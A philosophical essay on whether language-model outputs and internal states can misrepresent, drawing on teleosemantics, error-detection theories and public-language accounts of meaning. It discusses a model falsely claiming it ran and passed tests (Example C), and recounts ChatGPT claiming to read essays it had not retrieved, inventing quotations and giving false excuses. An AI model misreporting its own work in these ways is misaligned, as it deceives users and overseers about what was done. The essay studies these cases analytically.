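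If the function of a network is to predict text, a fluent falsehood may not be a malfunction. In this example, a network that reliably produced true statements would be the faulty one. The software also chooses tokens at random according to the network's probabilities, so even if those probabilities match the training text perfectly, it will sometimes pick an unlikely token and produce a false sentence. The network has still done what training selected it to do.

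Williams gives an example in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, hardly anyone hears about it, and a model keeps answering "Warsaw". The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, because people still write "Warsaw".

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, offers a formal argument that the word probabilities a model learns can be independent of whether sentences are true. Let R(x) be the state of the world that a sentence x describes, and let V be a function that gives 1 to states of the world that obtain and 0 to the rest. V₀ is the function for the actual world. Given training text C and a prompt P, the model outputs the sentence y that it finds most probable. The theorem is that y can be the most probable sentence without V₀(R(y)) being 1. The proof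 is short:

1. Take two possible worlds, one in which y is true and one in which it is false.
2. The model observes only C and P, and not which world is actual.
3. So it outputs y in either case.
4. The actual world may be the one in which y is false.

A second theorem extends this to training text that contains only true sentences. Every sentence in the text is now true in both worlds, but y, a new sentence, is true in only one.

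The proofs hold the training text fixed while the facts vary. This fits the Kraków case, where the capital moves after training has ended. But real text depends on the facts. If Kraków had been the capital for the last century, people would have written that it was, and the model would have learned different probabilities. The model's output therefore depends on the facts through the training text, even though knowing the facts wouldn't help us predict the output once we knew the text. Similarly, a historian's conclusions can depend on what happened even though the historian has only documents to go on.

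Two other assumptions are too strong for real text. Bouyamourn assumes that each sentence describes exactly one state of the world, which is untrue of ambiguous sentences and of sentences with "I" or "here". The second proof also assumes that facts can vary freely, but they constrain one another. For example, a text that correctly gives the dates of Peano's birth and death rules out many other claims about his life. The result means that nothing in this kind of training guarantees truth. Bouyamourn says explicitly that it doesn't mean models always hallucinate.

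The theorem also assumes that sentences have content, since R assigns each one a state of the world. It therefore can't show that a model's output lacks content. It shows only that output with a given content can be false, which every theory of false assertion has to allow.

### States that help prediction by tracking the world

A network selected for prediction might still contain states with other functions. An activation might contribute to prediction by keeping track of something outside the text, just as a heart contributes to survival by pumping blood.

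The clearest example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict the next move in lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers didn't give it the rules or a description of the board. They could still read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and when they edited those activations, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training kept these states because tracking the board helped to predict the next move. If so, an activation that marks a square as black when it holds a white disc misrepresents the board, even though the model was never trained to describe the board.

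It is less clear how far this extends. Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence that Othello-GPT relies partly on a patchwork of rules of thumb. Also, a list of moves determines the board exactly, in a way that a biography doesn't determine the life it describes. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say the argument from pretraining is more tentative than their argument from later training, and most plausible for formally constrained domains like games.

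Outside games, much of the evidence comes from *structural correspondence*. Two sets correspond structurally if we can pair their members so that relations within one set mirror relations within the other. For example, towns that are close together appear as neighbouring dots on a map. Researchers have found that models' activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, and that activations for places and events reflect where the places are and when the events happened.

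Such correspondences are too easy to find to settle what a state represents. Williams imagines that the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain doesn't represent the asteroids. For a correspondence to fix content, Williams argues, the system must exploit it, which requires two things:

- **The system's processing must respond to the internal relations.** Slight differences in colour between neurons might mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them.
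- **The correspondence must help to explain the system's success at its task.** The asteroids fail this test, because they make no difference to whether the frog catches flies.

Some evidence suggests that models meet the first requirement. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?". At certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activations, which turned a tendency to answer "Poland" into a tendency to answer "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, the right capital often became more likely. For example, "China" became "Beijing". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so it can't be the whole mechanism.

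The second requirement is harder to test, because the vectors might correspond either to the relation between countries and their capitals or to the pattern in which people use the names. These two structures mostly match, but probably not everywhere, since "Australia" may well occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Williams proposes adjusting the activations to fit one structure better, then the other, and seeing which change improves the model's performance more.

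In such a test, the performance of a model with only pretraining should be measured by the probability it gives to the words people actually write. Williams notes that an experiment by Chen and colleagues came close to such a test. They pushed activations away from a city's true coordinates and found that the models got worse at naming its country. But they scored the answers against the facts, although the models had learned only to predict text, and they didn't test the rival structure.

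The experiment could also show that a false sentence came from an accurate state. Williams imagines a model that has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might first represent the correct capital and then shift its answer towards a likely mistake. It would then write a false sentence, possibly without any internal state misrepresenting anything.

### Whether training on feedback makes truth the standard

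Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is about what happens after pretraining. They ask what could give a model's states *referential grounding*, which connects a representation to the thing it is about without an interpreter. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions. The states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

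They think the first condition is easy to meet, because training text connects a model to things like enriched uranium through other people, much as the history of a name connects Luke to Peano. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) agrees that this indirectness is not a special obstacle. According to the paper, the difficulty is whether a model's functions can involve particular things in the world.

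For the second condition, they distinguish a model's *proximate* function from its *ultimate* functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on text. An ultimate function is something the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world correctly. They argue that training on human feedback can supply one:

1. Developers ask people to rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness.
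2. Whether an answer meets that standard depends on how the world is.
3. Training strengthens internal states that help the model give answers that meet it.
4. So those states have the function of carrying information about the world.
5. When the model gives a false answer, it fails to perform this function, and so misrepresents.

Williams reaches a similar conclusion. Pretraining penalizes a false answer only if the answer is also improbable, whereas human feedback can penalize an answer for being false.

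The argument makes content depend entirely on the past. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a conclusion like Wheeler's about a network that matches a trained one by accident: its states would represent nothing, and none of its outputs would be correct or incorrect in their own right. Many people will find this hard to accept, because no measurement could tell the two networks apart. It is less of a problem for the printed sentences, which might still be false in English for other reasons. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even brief further training would start to give the accidental network functions.

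### Facts or human approval

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses teleosemantics to reach a different conclusion. It argues that a pretrained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects those states towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in people's ratings of outputs. On this view, a model can still be competent about the world, at least in the sense of understanding it, without having states directed at the world.

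If the model's state in Example A represents what people believe about the incompleteness theorem, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" still reflects an error, because informed people credit Gödel, but the error is about what people believe. If the raters share a misconception, a model that repeats it has represented their beliefs correctly.

The comparison with the frog supports this challenge. A pellet that looks like a fly doesn't feed the frog, so natural selection responds to the difference between flies and things that look like them. But a false answer that convinces the rater earns as much reward as a true one. *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (Cojocariu 2026) objects that a model's history of selection gets its connection to the world from the human raters. Teleosemantics gained its credibility from animals without language, whose success at feeding and fleeing depended directly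 on their surroundings.

However, the challenge may also rule out what we ordinarily say about the meaning of children's words. A child learns many words from adults who approve of some uses and correct others, and we don't conclude that the child's word "dog" represents adults' beliefs about dogs. This may be partly because children also meet dogs, but they learn "uranium" and "Gödel" almost entirely from other people, and those words are still about uranium and Gödel.

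If raters look up each claim, their approval depends on the facts, and it is reasonable to say that training selects for truth. But if they reward whatever sounds right, truth explains little about which internal states training preserves. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is therefore stronger for subjects that raters know or check than for subjects on which they guess.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant suggests that a language model's target is a class of appropriate linguistic output that its makers have constructed, and that people mostly use the model to generate fictitious instances of that class. Example B fits this description well, since an invented citation can closely imitate a real one. On this account, the citation is an error only if the makers' idea of appropriate output requires the cited article to exist.

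### Which kinds of training make a falsehood a malfunction

If functions come from selection, a model has the function of getting something right only if getting it right affected the model's training. So a model can have this function for one sentence it produces but not for another.

In Example C, the model falsely reports that the tests ran and passed. In pretraining, the penalty for such a sentence would be low wherever programmers tend to write it, whether or not anything ran. Raters who saw only the final message couldn't tell an honest report from an invented one, so their feedback wouldn't help. Their feedback would help if they compared the message with the log.

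Automatic checks can stop the reward from depending on what people believe. When a program runs the model's code and rewards it for passing a set of tests, code that fails them gets no reward, even if a person would have found it convincing. This is closer to the frog's situation, although the function may then be to pass those tests rather than to write correct code. But even a perfect test of the code doesn't check the report in Example C, so a model that wrote good code and lied about testing it would get the full reward. The false report would be a failure of the kind that teleosemantics requires only if the reward depended on the log.

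Adding images to the input doesn't by itself change the answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Its training rewarded correct pairings within the data, and they see no obvious way for this to give it the function of representing the world accurately. They are more optimistic about recent systems that learn to control robots, because their training can favour internal states that help the robot's actions succeed. If such a system represents a cup as being on the left when it is on the right, the robot fails to pick it up.

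A prompt might also create a temporary function. In one experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, researchers gave GPT-3 examples that paired colour words with numerical colour codes, then asked it to continue with new colours. The examples set a standard that depended on the colours. Some research suggests that processing such examples works like a brief episode of training. But the weights don't change, so any function gained lasts only as long as the prompt is in use. Whether this counts as selection is also debatable, since no earlier attempt by the model has succeeded or failed.

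Even when training rewards truth, the internal states it produces may not match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of these states are partly or wholly "alien", because models learn under pressures so unlike ours. An activation that researchers label *horse* might have the function of tracking some other feature of the world that was useful for prediction and reward. It could then be correct when a cow triggered it, even though the sentence it helped produce, "There is a horse outside", was false.

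## Content from errors the system can detect

If training gave an activation the function of tracking horses, the activation misrepresents when a cow sets it off at night, even if nothing in the network ever responds to the mistake. Only someone who knows both the activation's function and what set it off can tell that it is wrong. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard holds that this is not enough, and that a state represents something *for a system* only if the system itself could detect that the state was wrong. He calls this requirement *system-detectable error*.

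### Errors that only an observer can see

In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter "s", but only for people who already know the letter, the dots and the rule that connects them. In *Interactivism*, Bickhard says the same is true of natural connections. The number of neutrinos that a detector counts in a mine depends on nuclear fusion in the sun. Physicists can use the count to learn about fusion, but the detector can't. Likewise, if a system has an internal state that correlates with horses, a researcher who knows about the correlation can use it, but the correlation alone gives the system nothing to be right or wrong about.

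The argument for the requirement is roughly that a state is a representation for a system only if it can be true for that system, which requires that it could also have been false for it. If the system could never detect the error, the state is false only for an observer. But the observer can compare the state with the animal outside only by representing both the system and the animal, so appealing to an observer explains one set of representations by assuming another.

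A second argument starts from the fact that people and animals learn from their errors. Something must therefore be wrong with the old sceptical argument that we can never detect our own errors because we would have to step outside ourselves to compare our representations with the world. Bickhard, in *The Interactivist Model*, rejects any theory of content that would make learning from error impossible.

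The argument from learning shows that some systems can detect some of their errors, but not that every representation belongs to such a system. Someone can accept everything Bickhard says about learning and still think that a frog's state represents flies, even though the frog never learns to ignore pellets. The stronger claim therefore depends on the first argument, particularly on the idea that content has to be content *for* the system.

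### How an interaction can fail

A frog might have two flies and a worm within reach while the shadow of a hawk passes overhead. It has to select one action from several, so something in the frog must keep track of which actions are available and where each would lead. If this required the frog to represent flies or eating, the theory would assume what it is trying to explain. Bickhard avoids this by using pointers, like those in a computer program, which can pick out a part of the system without representing anything:

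1. **An indicated interaction.** An internal state points to a routine, such as flicking the tongue to the left, as one that the frog could now carry out.
2. **An anticipated outcome.** The state also points to another internal state, in which the routine should end. This might be whatever state normally follows swallowing.
3. **Implicit truth conditions.** The routine will end there only if the environment cooperates, for instance if there is something edible to the left. Nothing in the frog lists these conditions. The indication presupposes them, and it is true if they hold.
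4. **Registered failure.** If the frog flicks its tongue and ends up in some other state, the indication was false. The mismatch is a fact about the frog's own workings, so it can change what the frog does next.

The indication exists whether or not anything edible is there, so it can be false.

This account separates *contact* from *content*. The activity in the frog's visual system that normally occurs when a fly is near puts the frog in contact with flies, and natural selection can favour that sensitivity. For Bickhard, this activity only sets up the indication, which has content about what the frog can do, and does not itself represent flies. He likewise holds that a trained neural network sorts its inputs into classes, which may help a larger system set up indications, but that the sorting is not a representation for the network.

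A theory of this kind must eventually explain thoughts about objects and abstractions as well as about food. A child can look at a toy block, turn it, drop it or chew it, and each of these interactions leaves the others available. The whole pattern of possible interactions survives putting the block away in a box, but not burning it. Bickhard suggests that representing an object means having a stable pattern of indications that such interactions are possible. For numbers, he imagines a second system that interacts with the first and can register that the first has repeated a routine three times. He offers these as sketches to show that the problem is not hopeless, and they are still far from explaining how a system could represent the claim that Peano proved a theorem.

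### Whether a system must inspect its own past

Bickhard argues that the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Fodor cannot meet his requirement. To detect an error in its representation of a fly, a frog would have to compare what that state is supposed to represent with what is actually there. On Millikan's theory, this would require knowing the state's evolutionary history, and on Fodor's, knowing which causes of the state depend on which others. No animal or machine can inspect such facts about itself. Even if it could, it would still have to represent what was actually there, which is the ability the theory was supposed to explain.

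But a system can detect that a state is wrong without knowing what gave the state its content. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse can hear it moo and change their mind, because the mistaken state led them to expect something else. They don't need a view on whether evolution or asymmetric dependence determines content. A state's history could therefore determine what it means while some present mechanism detects the error.

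In *I Err, Therefore I Think*, Bielecka (2019) agrees with Bickhard that a system must be able to detect its own errors and that Dretske, Fodor and Millikan did not explain how. She stays within teleosemantics, however, and adds an *inconsistency condition*, under which a system has access to whether its representations are adequate as long as it can detect inconsistencies in its information.

Bickhard also objects to theories based on history for another reason. Millikan imagined a lion that comes into existence by accident and is identical, molecule for molecule, to a lion in a zoo. On her theory, the accidental lion's heart has no function, although it pumps blood just as well. Bickhard concludes that functions of this kind make no difference to what happens. On his own account, a process serves a function if it helps to maintain a system that would otherwise run down. A candle flame,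 for example, keeps itself hot enough to burn and draws in fresh air. A bacterium can also adjust to its circumstances, by swimming on when it is moving towards more sugar and tumbling when it isn't. On this account, the accidental lion's heart would serve a function as soon as it started pumping blood.

This account of function would avoid the awkward result that a trained network has representations while an accidental copy of it has none. But it creates a bigger problem for language models, because their outputs don't keep them running the way heat keeps a flame burning. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, conclude that a language model generates no norms or goals of its own and is not even directly affected by its own activity. If they are right, a model would have no representations of its own on Bickhard's full theory, however many checks it ran. The requirement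 that errors be detectable doesn't depend on this account of function, though, and Bielecka keeps the requirement without the account.

### Content as the target of learning

When Cameron Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at the zoo, she called it a big kitty. It is natural to say that her inner state meant *cat*, since that explains her mistake. But this is hard to justify under a theory that bases the state's content on her history. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so there was no time when the state responded to cats but not to tigers.

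Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, bases a state's content on where learning is heading. Suppose a learner has a state that responds to both cats and tigers. She would soon find out that tigers differ from cats, and the state would then become a better guide to cats. On Buckner's definition, if a state N currently responds to a set of features F, such as fur, whiskers and a tail, in an environment E, then its content is the property F+ that properly working error-correction would be systematically likely to make N indicate better in E, if it revised N at all.

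Buckner has in mind learning by prediction. In one model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, a network predicts its next input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts its connections to reduce the difference. It has fewer internal units than inputs, so it can't memorise everything. It has to merge patterns that predict the same results and separate patterns that predict different ones. Over time, its states settle on groups of features that reliably occur together. For simple animals, these groups usually correspond to natural kinds, like ducks.

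On Buckner's account, a state's content depends on revisions that have not happened yet, but this doesn't require the future to affect the present, because the system never compares its state with the final target. If a plastic decoy activates the *duck* state, the system predicts quacking and feathers because it has learned to associate them with ducks. When they don't appear, the prediction has failed, so no outside authority has to tell the system that the object isn't a duck. A particular revision can also be a mistake, but a bad revision will tend to produce more failed predictions and so more revisions.

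In Buckner's theory, the system computes its errors from features it can already detect, and a state's content is the thing in the world that the state would track better once corrected. A state can therefore be about ducks even if it currently tracks them poorly.

A drawback of this account is that it attributes simpler content to a system that can't improve. Some frogs apparently never stop snapping at pellets, and Buckner denies that their states have forward-looking content, although those states may have simpler content from evolution or conditioning.

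### When correcting an error involves content

Alice waits for a bus that usually comes at 9:05, not knowing that the company cancelled the service the day before. Her plan fails, but she isn't irrational. The best explanation for the failure is that she misrepresents the situation. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, use this example to argue that we need representations to explain how rational agents fail and how they learn from failure. They define the content of a representation as its satisfaction conditions.

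Bielecka and Miłkowski don't think that every device that corrects something has representations. The Watt governor controls the speed of a steam engine with a pair of spinning weights. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and partly close a valve. This reduces departures from the right speed, but the governor can't respond to errors in how its weights show the speed. A more advanced controller could compare two independent speed indicators and adjust if they disagreed. For Bielecka and Miłkowski, detecting a discrepancy is relevant to content only if it affects a further mechanism that is sensitive to the representation's accuracy.

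The theory could be circular if the mechanism had to understand a representation before it could detect that the representation was inaccurate. *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, a chapter by the same two philosophers, argues that the mechanism only has to check coherence, which is purely computational. A controller can detect that two readings conflict without representing what either means.

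However, coherent representations can still be inaccurate. Two gauges with the same fault agree but are both wrong, so comparing them is informative only to the extent that they can fail separately. Buckner also requires more than Bielecka and Miłkowski do. On his theory, an agent must be disposed to revise its representation after detecting the error, so that it makes the mistake less often in future.

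### A criterion for checkable assertions

There seems to be little published work that applies these theories to language models in any detail. The criterion that follows is a reconstruction from their common idea, and none of these philosophers states it in this form. Put as a formula, an assertion p is *checkable* by a system S if S has an available operation k for which

P(outcome | p) ≠ P(outcome | not p),

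where the outcome is a result of k, and that outcome can alter S's later processing.

In Example B, a model cites an article that doesn't exist. Suppose that a model invents 20% of its citations, and that a library search finds nothing for 95% of the invented ones and 5% of the real ones. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the citation is invented rises from 0.20 to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04), or about 0.83. If the search were equally likely to find nothing for real and invented citations, it would not be a check, because the probability would stay at 0.20. It also would not be a check *by the network* if the result appeared on the user's screen but never reached the network.

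An assertion is checkable if the system has the means to check it, even if it never does. A model that invents a citation without using its search tool has failed to do something it could have done, unlike a model that has no search tool.

The formula contains p, so we must already know what the assertion means before we can apply it. We can use it to determine whether a system could detect that an assertion is false, but not to explain what gives the assertion its content. For that we would need something like Buckner's theory, or another source of meaning. The criterion is also easier to satisfy than Bielecka and Miłkowski's condition. If invented titles were usually longer than real ones, a program that flagged long titles would meet the criterion, even though it could not respond if the pattern changed and its flags became misleading.

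### Four kinds of system

When a model with fixed weights and no tools produces Example B, it runs no search or other operation afterward whose result could depend on whether the article is real. Bielecka and Miłkowski observe that trained networks often contain no discrepancy detection while in use. Outside training, nothing computes the penalty for a bad prediction, even if the probability of each next token counts as an anticipation that the next token may not match. A surprising reply from a user does affect the network's later activations, but mainly as evidence about the user's text. Unless some internal signal related to truth influences what the model writes next, only the reader is in a position to detect the error.

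Software can feed a model's answer back into the same network and ask whether it is correct, and the verdict can change what the model writes next. Whether the verdict depends on the truth is less clear, because that depends on what we allow to vary. If the facts changed and the weights did not, the verdict would stay the same. For example, if Poland moved its capital to Kraków, the model would give the same verdict on "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" as before, so rereading cannot check that statement. But if we compare many of the model's statements about capitals, it may well object to a larger share of the false ones than of the true ones, because most of its training text was right.

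Rereading can therefore help a model detect its false citations on average, though perhaps only weakly. If 20% of its citations were again false, and it objected to 40% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones, an objection would raise the probability that a citation was false from 0.20 to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.08), or 0.50.

Rereading detects a conflict between two products of the same training. This resembles Bielecka's inconsistency condition, but the two readings are not independent. A model that learned the wrong answer may give it again, and an invented citation can be consistent with everything else in the answer. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* (2020), a commentary on Bielecka's book whose title means "Is coherence a guide to truth?", defends coherence against apparent counterexamples. Even if coherence is generally a good guide, a second reading by the same network adds little when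 both readings share a fault.

**An agent with search and code execution.** With tools, the outcome can depend on something other than the weights, such as the library's records in a search or the code's behaviour in a test run. The process also resembles Bickhard's model, since the network requests an action, its activations may favour some results over others, and an unexpected result can change the next step. In an example from *When to Intervene?* (2026), an agent filling in a travel form selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. The paper calls it *self-recovery* when an agent resolves such an error through its own later reasoning and actions, without further outside help.

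Whether the system can detect an error depends on what counts as part of the system. If a separate program watches the agent and stops it when something goes wrong, the network and the program together have detected the error, but the network alone has detected it only if the program passes on the result. The same applies to Example C, "I ran the tests and they all passed". If the surrounding program keeps a log of tool requests but never lets the network read it, the network cannot check this false claim, although the user could do so in a few seconds.

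Pretraining registers errors that change the model's later processing, but these are errors in predicting text. As long as most writers still name Warsaw, pretraining penalizes "Kraków" as an error. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) similarly argues that current systems learn only from narrow families of error, such as failed next-token predictions or low scores from a reward model. When a human rater looks up a claim and marks the answer down, the rater detects the falsehood, and the network receives only a lower score.

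Buckner sets aside *supervised* learning, in which an outside source supplies the right answer, because that source already determines what counts as correct, which a theory of content has to explain. Next-token prediction is closer to the kind of learning he means, since the text itself provides the comparison. It is harder to say what a network's states come to track better through such learning. Text about ducks has the patterns it has partly because of ducks, so further training could make a state a better guide to ducks, but where most writers share a misconception, it makes the state a better guide to the misconception. The penalty for prediction errors is not enough to settle what a state tracks. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call it a *redescription fallacy* to infer from the fact that pretraining minimises errors in predicting tokens that models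 only predict tokens.

A frozen model also raises a difficulty for Buckner's definition. On this definition, a state's content depends on how learning would revise the state if it revised it at all, so perhaps a deployed model keeps its contents because developers could resume training. But Buckner also wants the ability to detect and correct errors to be the agent's own, in which case the model would lose those contents when training stopped. It would be strange if stopping training changed what the activations were about, even though every weight stayed the same.

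### Claims that nobody can check

The claim that an even number of swallows flew over Cuneo on the day Peano was born clearly means something, although nobody can now check it. If a claim had to be checkable to have content, this one would have no content.

Bickhard requires only that a system be able to detect its errors fallibly and occasionally, so he need not demand a separate check for each claim. A defender can add that the parts of the sentence appear in other sentences that people can check. We can count swallows today, travel to Cuneo and look up Peano's date of birth. If the parts get their content from such uses, the whole sentence can get its content from them. Buckner sets a stricter limit on forward-looking contents, which cannot go beyond what the agent could ever learn to distinguish. But he also allows for content that depends on language and communication with others, and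 the claim about the swallows could have content of that kind.

These replies work for people, who can check many things. They work less well for a model that can check nothing, because its own states would have no checkable uses from which to inherit content. The sentence it prints could still be false, given what the words mean in English.

The verificationists, who did tie meaning to checking, ran into two main problems. If they required conclusive proof, scientific laws would be meaningless, since no number of observations can prove that all metals expand when heated. In 1936 the philosopher A. J. Ayer proposed a weaker test, on which a sentence is meaningful if it implies some observation when combined with other premises that do not imply the observation by themselves. But any sentence N passes this test, as Ayer later accepted. For any observation O, we can add the premise "if N, then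 O", which together with N implies O.

The checkability criterion has a related weakness. Suppose a sentence combines "the code passes the tests" with the claim about the swallows, and each claim is independently true with probability 1/2. If both claims are true, the tests pass with probability 1. If at least one is false, they pass with probability 1/3, because the code is fine in only one of the three remaining cases. The two probabilities differ, so the combined claim counts as checkable, although running the tests provides no evidence about swallows. Example C has the same form, since running the tests now bears on only one of its two claims. We should therefore apply the criterion to each claim in a sentence separately.

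Used in this way, the criterion doesn't repeat the verificationists' mistake, because an assertion that a particular system can't check can still be meaningful and false. A theory that made a sentence's meaning depend on whether a particular system could check it would be less plausible than verificationism, because Example B would lose its meaning whenever the library's website went down. Making the content of a system's *own* states depend on its checks is less absurd.

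### Failed checks with several explanations

A search that finds no article doesn't prove that the article doesn't exist. The title may be misspelled, the library's index may be incomplete, or the connection may have failed. Bickhard acknowledges that, in general, an interaction presupposes many things about the environment, and its failure indicates only that at least one of them was false.

This affects content as well as evidence. If the failure counts equally against everything the interaction presupposed, it is hard to see why the state should represent *this article exists* rather than *this article exists, the index is complete and the connection works*. Bickhard accepts that implicit content has no definite limit and that no list of conditions could exhaust it. That may be acceptable for a frog's tongue-flick, but we want to say that Example B is about an article.

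A second check with different presuppositions can narrow down the cause of an error. The agent could search for another article that it knows is in the same journal. If it finds that one, the index and the connection are probably working. It could also look through the journal's own table of contents, which doesn't depend on the library's index. Bielecka and Miłkowski's controller uses two speed indicators in the same way. Buckner's learner does something similar over a longer period, since a revision based on the wrong diagnosis tends to lead to further errors. Both replies require a system that can make several different checks and keep the results. An agent with frozen weights can do this within one task, but it loses the correction when the next task begins unless the surrounding program saves what it found.

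### Whether a check reaches beyond the system's own states

In Bickhard's model, the anticipated outcome has to be internal to the system to avoid circularity. One could object that the indication is then only about the system's future internal state. Bickhard would reply that its truth depends on whether the environment would bring about that state. But this makes the indication true in *any* environment that would do so. If a laboratory fed a frog artificial pellets that had every effect on it that flies do, the frog would never be wrong. Bickhard accepts that the frog doesn't represent flies, only a chance to flick its tongue and eat, and he considers it a strength of the theory that such content leaves much unspecified.

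It is a weakness for assertions. On this account, Example B's content for an agent would be something like *a search will return a matching record*. If someone had put a fake record in the library's database, the agent's indication would be true, but the citation would still be false.

Buckner draws a better answer from a dispute about animals. Ravens behave differently when another raven is watching them hide food. Sceptics suggest that they only respond to where the other bird's head and eyes are pointing, without representing *seeing*. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to look through a peephole to find food that an experimenter was hiding. The ravens then hid their own food next to an open peephole while a loudspeaker in the next room played raven sounds. No other bird was visible, so there was no gaze to respond to, but the ravens guarded their food much as they did when another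 raven could see them. Buckner argues that the ravens' state was about seeing all along, because they could connect it to a new sign of being seen, although not all sceptics agree.

A similar experiment could help with language models. Researchers could take an agent that has learned to check citations with a library search, plant a false record of an article, and then give the agent a new source, such as the publisher's own table of contents, in which the article is missing. An agent whose state concerned only what the search returns would have no reason to withdraw the citation. If the agent did withdraw it, and also responded sensibly to other new kinds of evidence, its state would more plausibly be about the article. A sceptic could still claim that the state is only about whether the article appears in the search results or the table of contents, and extend that list for each new source,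 but the same objection would apply to people, since every check a person makes also ends in some state of that person.

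## Content from the public language or an interpreter, and the denial of content

A librarian who looks for the article in Example B and finds that it doesn't exist will call the citation false. The librarian needs to understand English to do this, but doesn't need to know what the network's activations track or whether the system could have run a search. So perhaps the citation gets its content from English, whatever goes on inside the model, or from the interpretation that makes best sense of the system. Or the librarian may be mistaken, because the citation has no content.

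### Words that already have a use

Most theories of content based on causes, functions or error detection are mainly about mental states. Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that these are the wrong theories for judging a model's output. A word belongs to a language that existed before the speaker used it, while a perception doesn't depend on any such system, so producing a meaningful sentence may take less than having a meaningful thought. Grindrod doubts that a model's internal states represent the world but thinks its sentences can still be meaningful.

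One theory Grindrod applies comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that each name belongs to a practice with two kinds of participant. *Producers* deal directly with the bearer of the name and add information about it. *Consumers* only use what others have passed on, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly to settle which bearer they mean when several share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and so needs another way to settle which bearer is meant. One option is to make this depend on later events, such as how the conversation continues. But then whether a sentence was false when the model printed it could depend on what the user typed next.

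The other theory is Millikan's account of language, on which a word or grammatical form survives because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences survive largely because they give hearers true beliefs. They do this by corresponding to states of affairs, which is why they have truth conditions. A particular sentence inherits this function from its ancestors, even if no thought lies behind it. Example B therefore fails to perform its function, which is to give the reader a true belief about what someone published.

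A word inherits its function only if the function helps to explain why someone or something reproduced the word. A word's function doesn't explain the ants' trail. Grindrod argues that it does explain a language model's output, because training picks up the factors that led people to use each word, but that it doesn't explain the output of a program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before. But even that program relies on patterns that exist because people used words for a purpose, so its difference from a language model seems to be one of degree.

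Green offers a more direct argument, based on the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinctions between kinds of speech act. Someone who doesn't understand Swahili can utter "Mbwa anabweka" while knowing that it consists of a noun and a verb. This is a *phatic* act. If they also know that it means that the dog barks, they perform a *locutionary* act, and if they commit themselves to its being true, they perform an *illocutionary* act, such as asserting. Green's argument runs roughly as follows:

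1. To perform a phatic act, a speaker or machine only has to produce words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar.
2. Language models do this.
3. Words in a phatic act keep their ordinary meaning, which is why people can say something true in a language they don't understand.
4. So the words in a model's output have their ordinary meaning.

The argument applies more widely than Koch's argument from the history of names, because it also covers words like "every" and "and". But two languages could have the same grammar and different meanings, so sensitivity to grammar can't be what makes the words Swahili. Presumably they are Swahili because the speaker got them from people who speak it. Green offers the argument as an alternative to the causal theory, but it seems to depend on part of that theory.

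Ordinary meaning also leaves gaps. "The metal is not warm enough" has no definite content until we know whether someone is keeping food warm or working iron. Green suggests that a model's users can often fill such gaps by drawing on their own purposes.

### Meaningful output that is often false

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, start from complaints about chatbots. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It replied that it would read them as an editor would, and then praised an essay it had not retrieved. When she asked if it was really reading them, it answered that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she hadn't written. It later apologized, blaming restrictions on one website and falsely implying that it had read her articles on another. Stone and Stojnić point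 out that we can make these complaints only if the output has its ordinary meaning.

They describe a conflict between three claims: chatbot output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. They reject the second claim, for people as well as chatbots. Suppose a speaker wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but a slip of the tongue produces "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The sentence is false, and would lose the speaker a point in a quiz, although the speaker never intended to use the word "rats".

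Stone and Stojnić base their explanation on psychological models of speech production. In these models, a concept activates several related entries in the speaker's mental dictionary, and the most active entry controls what the speaker says. The speaker has used whichever word this process selected, and the word's meaning depends on its history. Stone and Stojnić think something similar happens in language models. Training separates occurrences of "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" from occurrences near "din" and "banging", and the resulting internal differences affect which words come next. No such selection occurs when a wave leaves the shape of a word in the sand.

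Pronouns are harder, because "she" can refer to different people on different occasions. Many philosophers think the speaker's intention determines the referent. Stone and Stojnić argue that linguistic rules do, and give as evidence the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". The sentence would make sense if "her" meant Thatcher, yet people reportedly hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". The proposed explanation is that when two clauses are presented as parallel, a pronoun in object position in the second refers to the object of the first, even if the result is odd.

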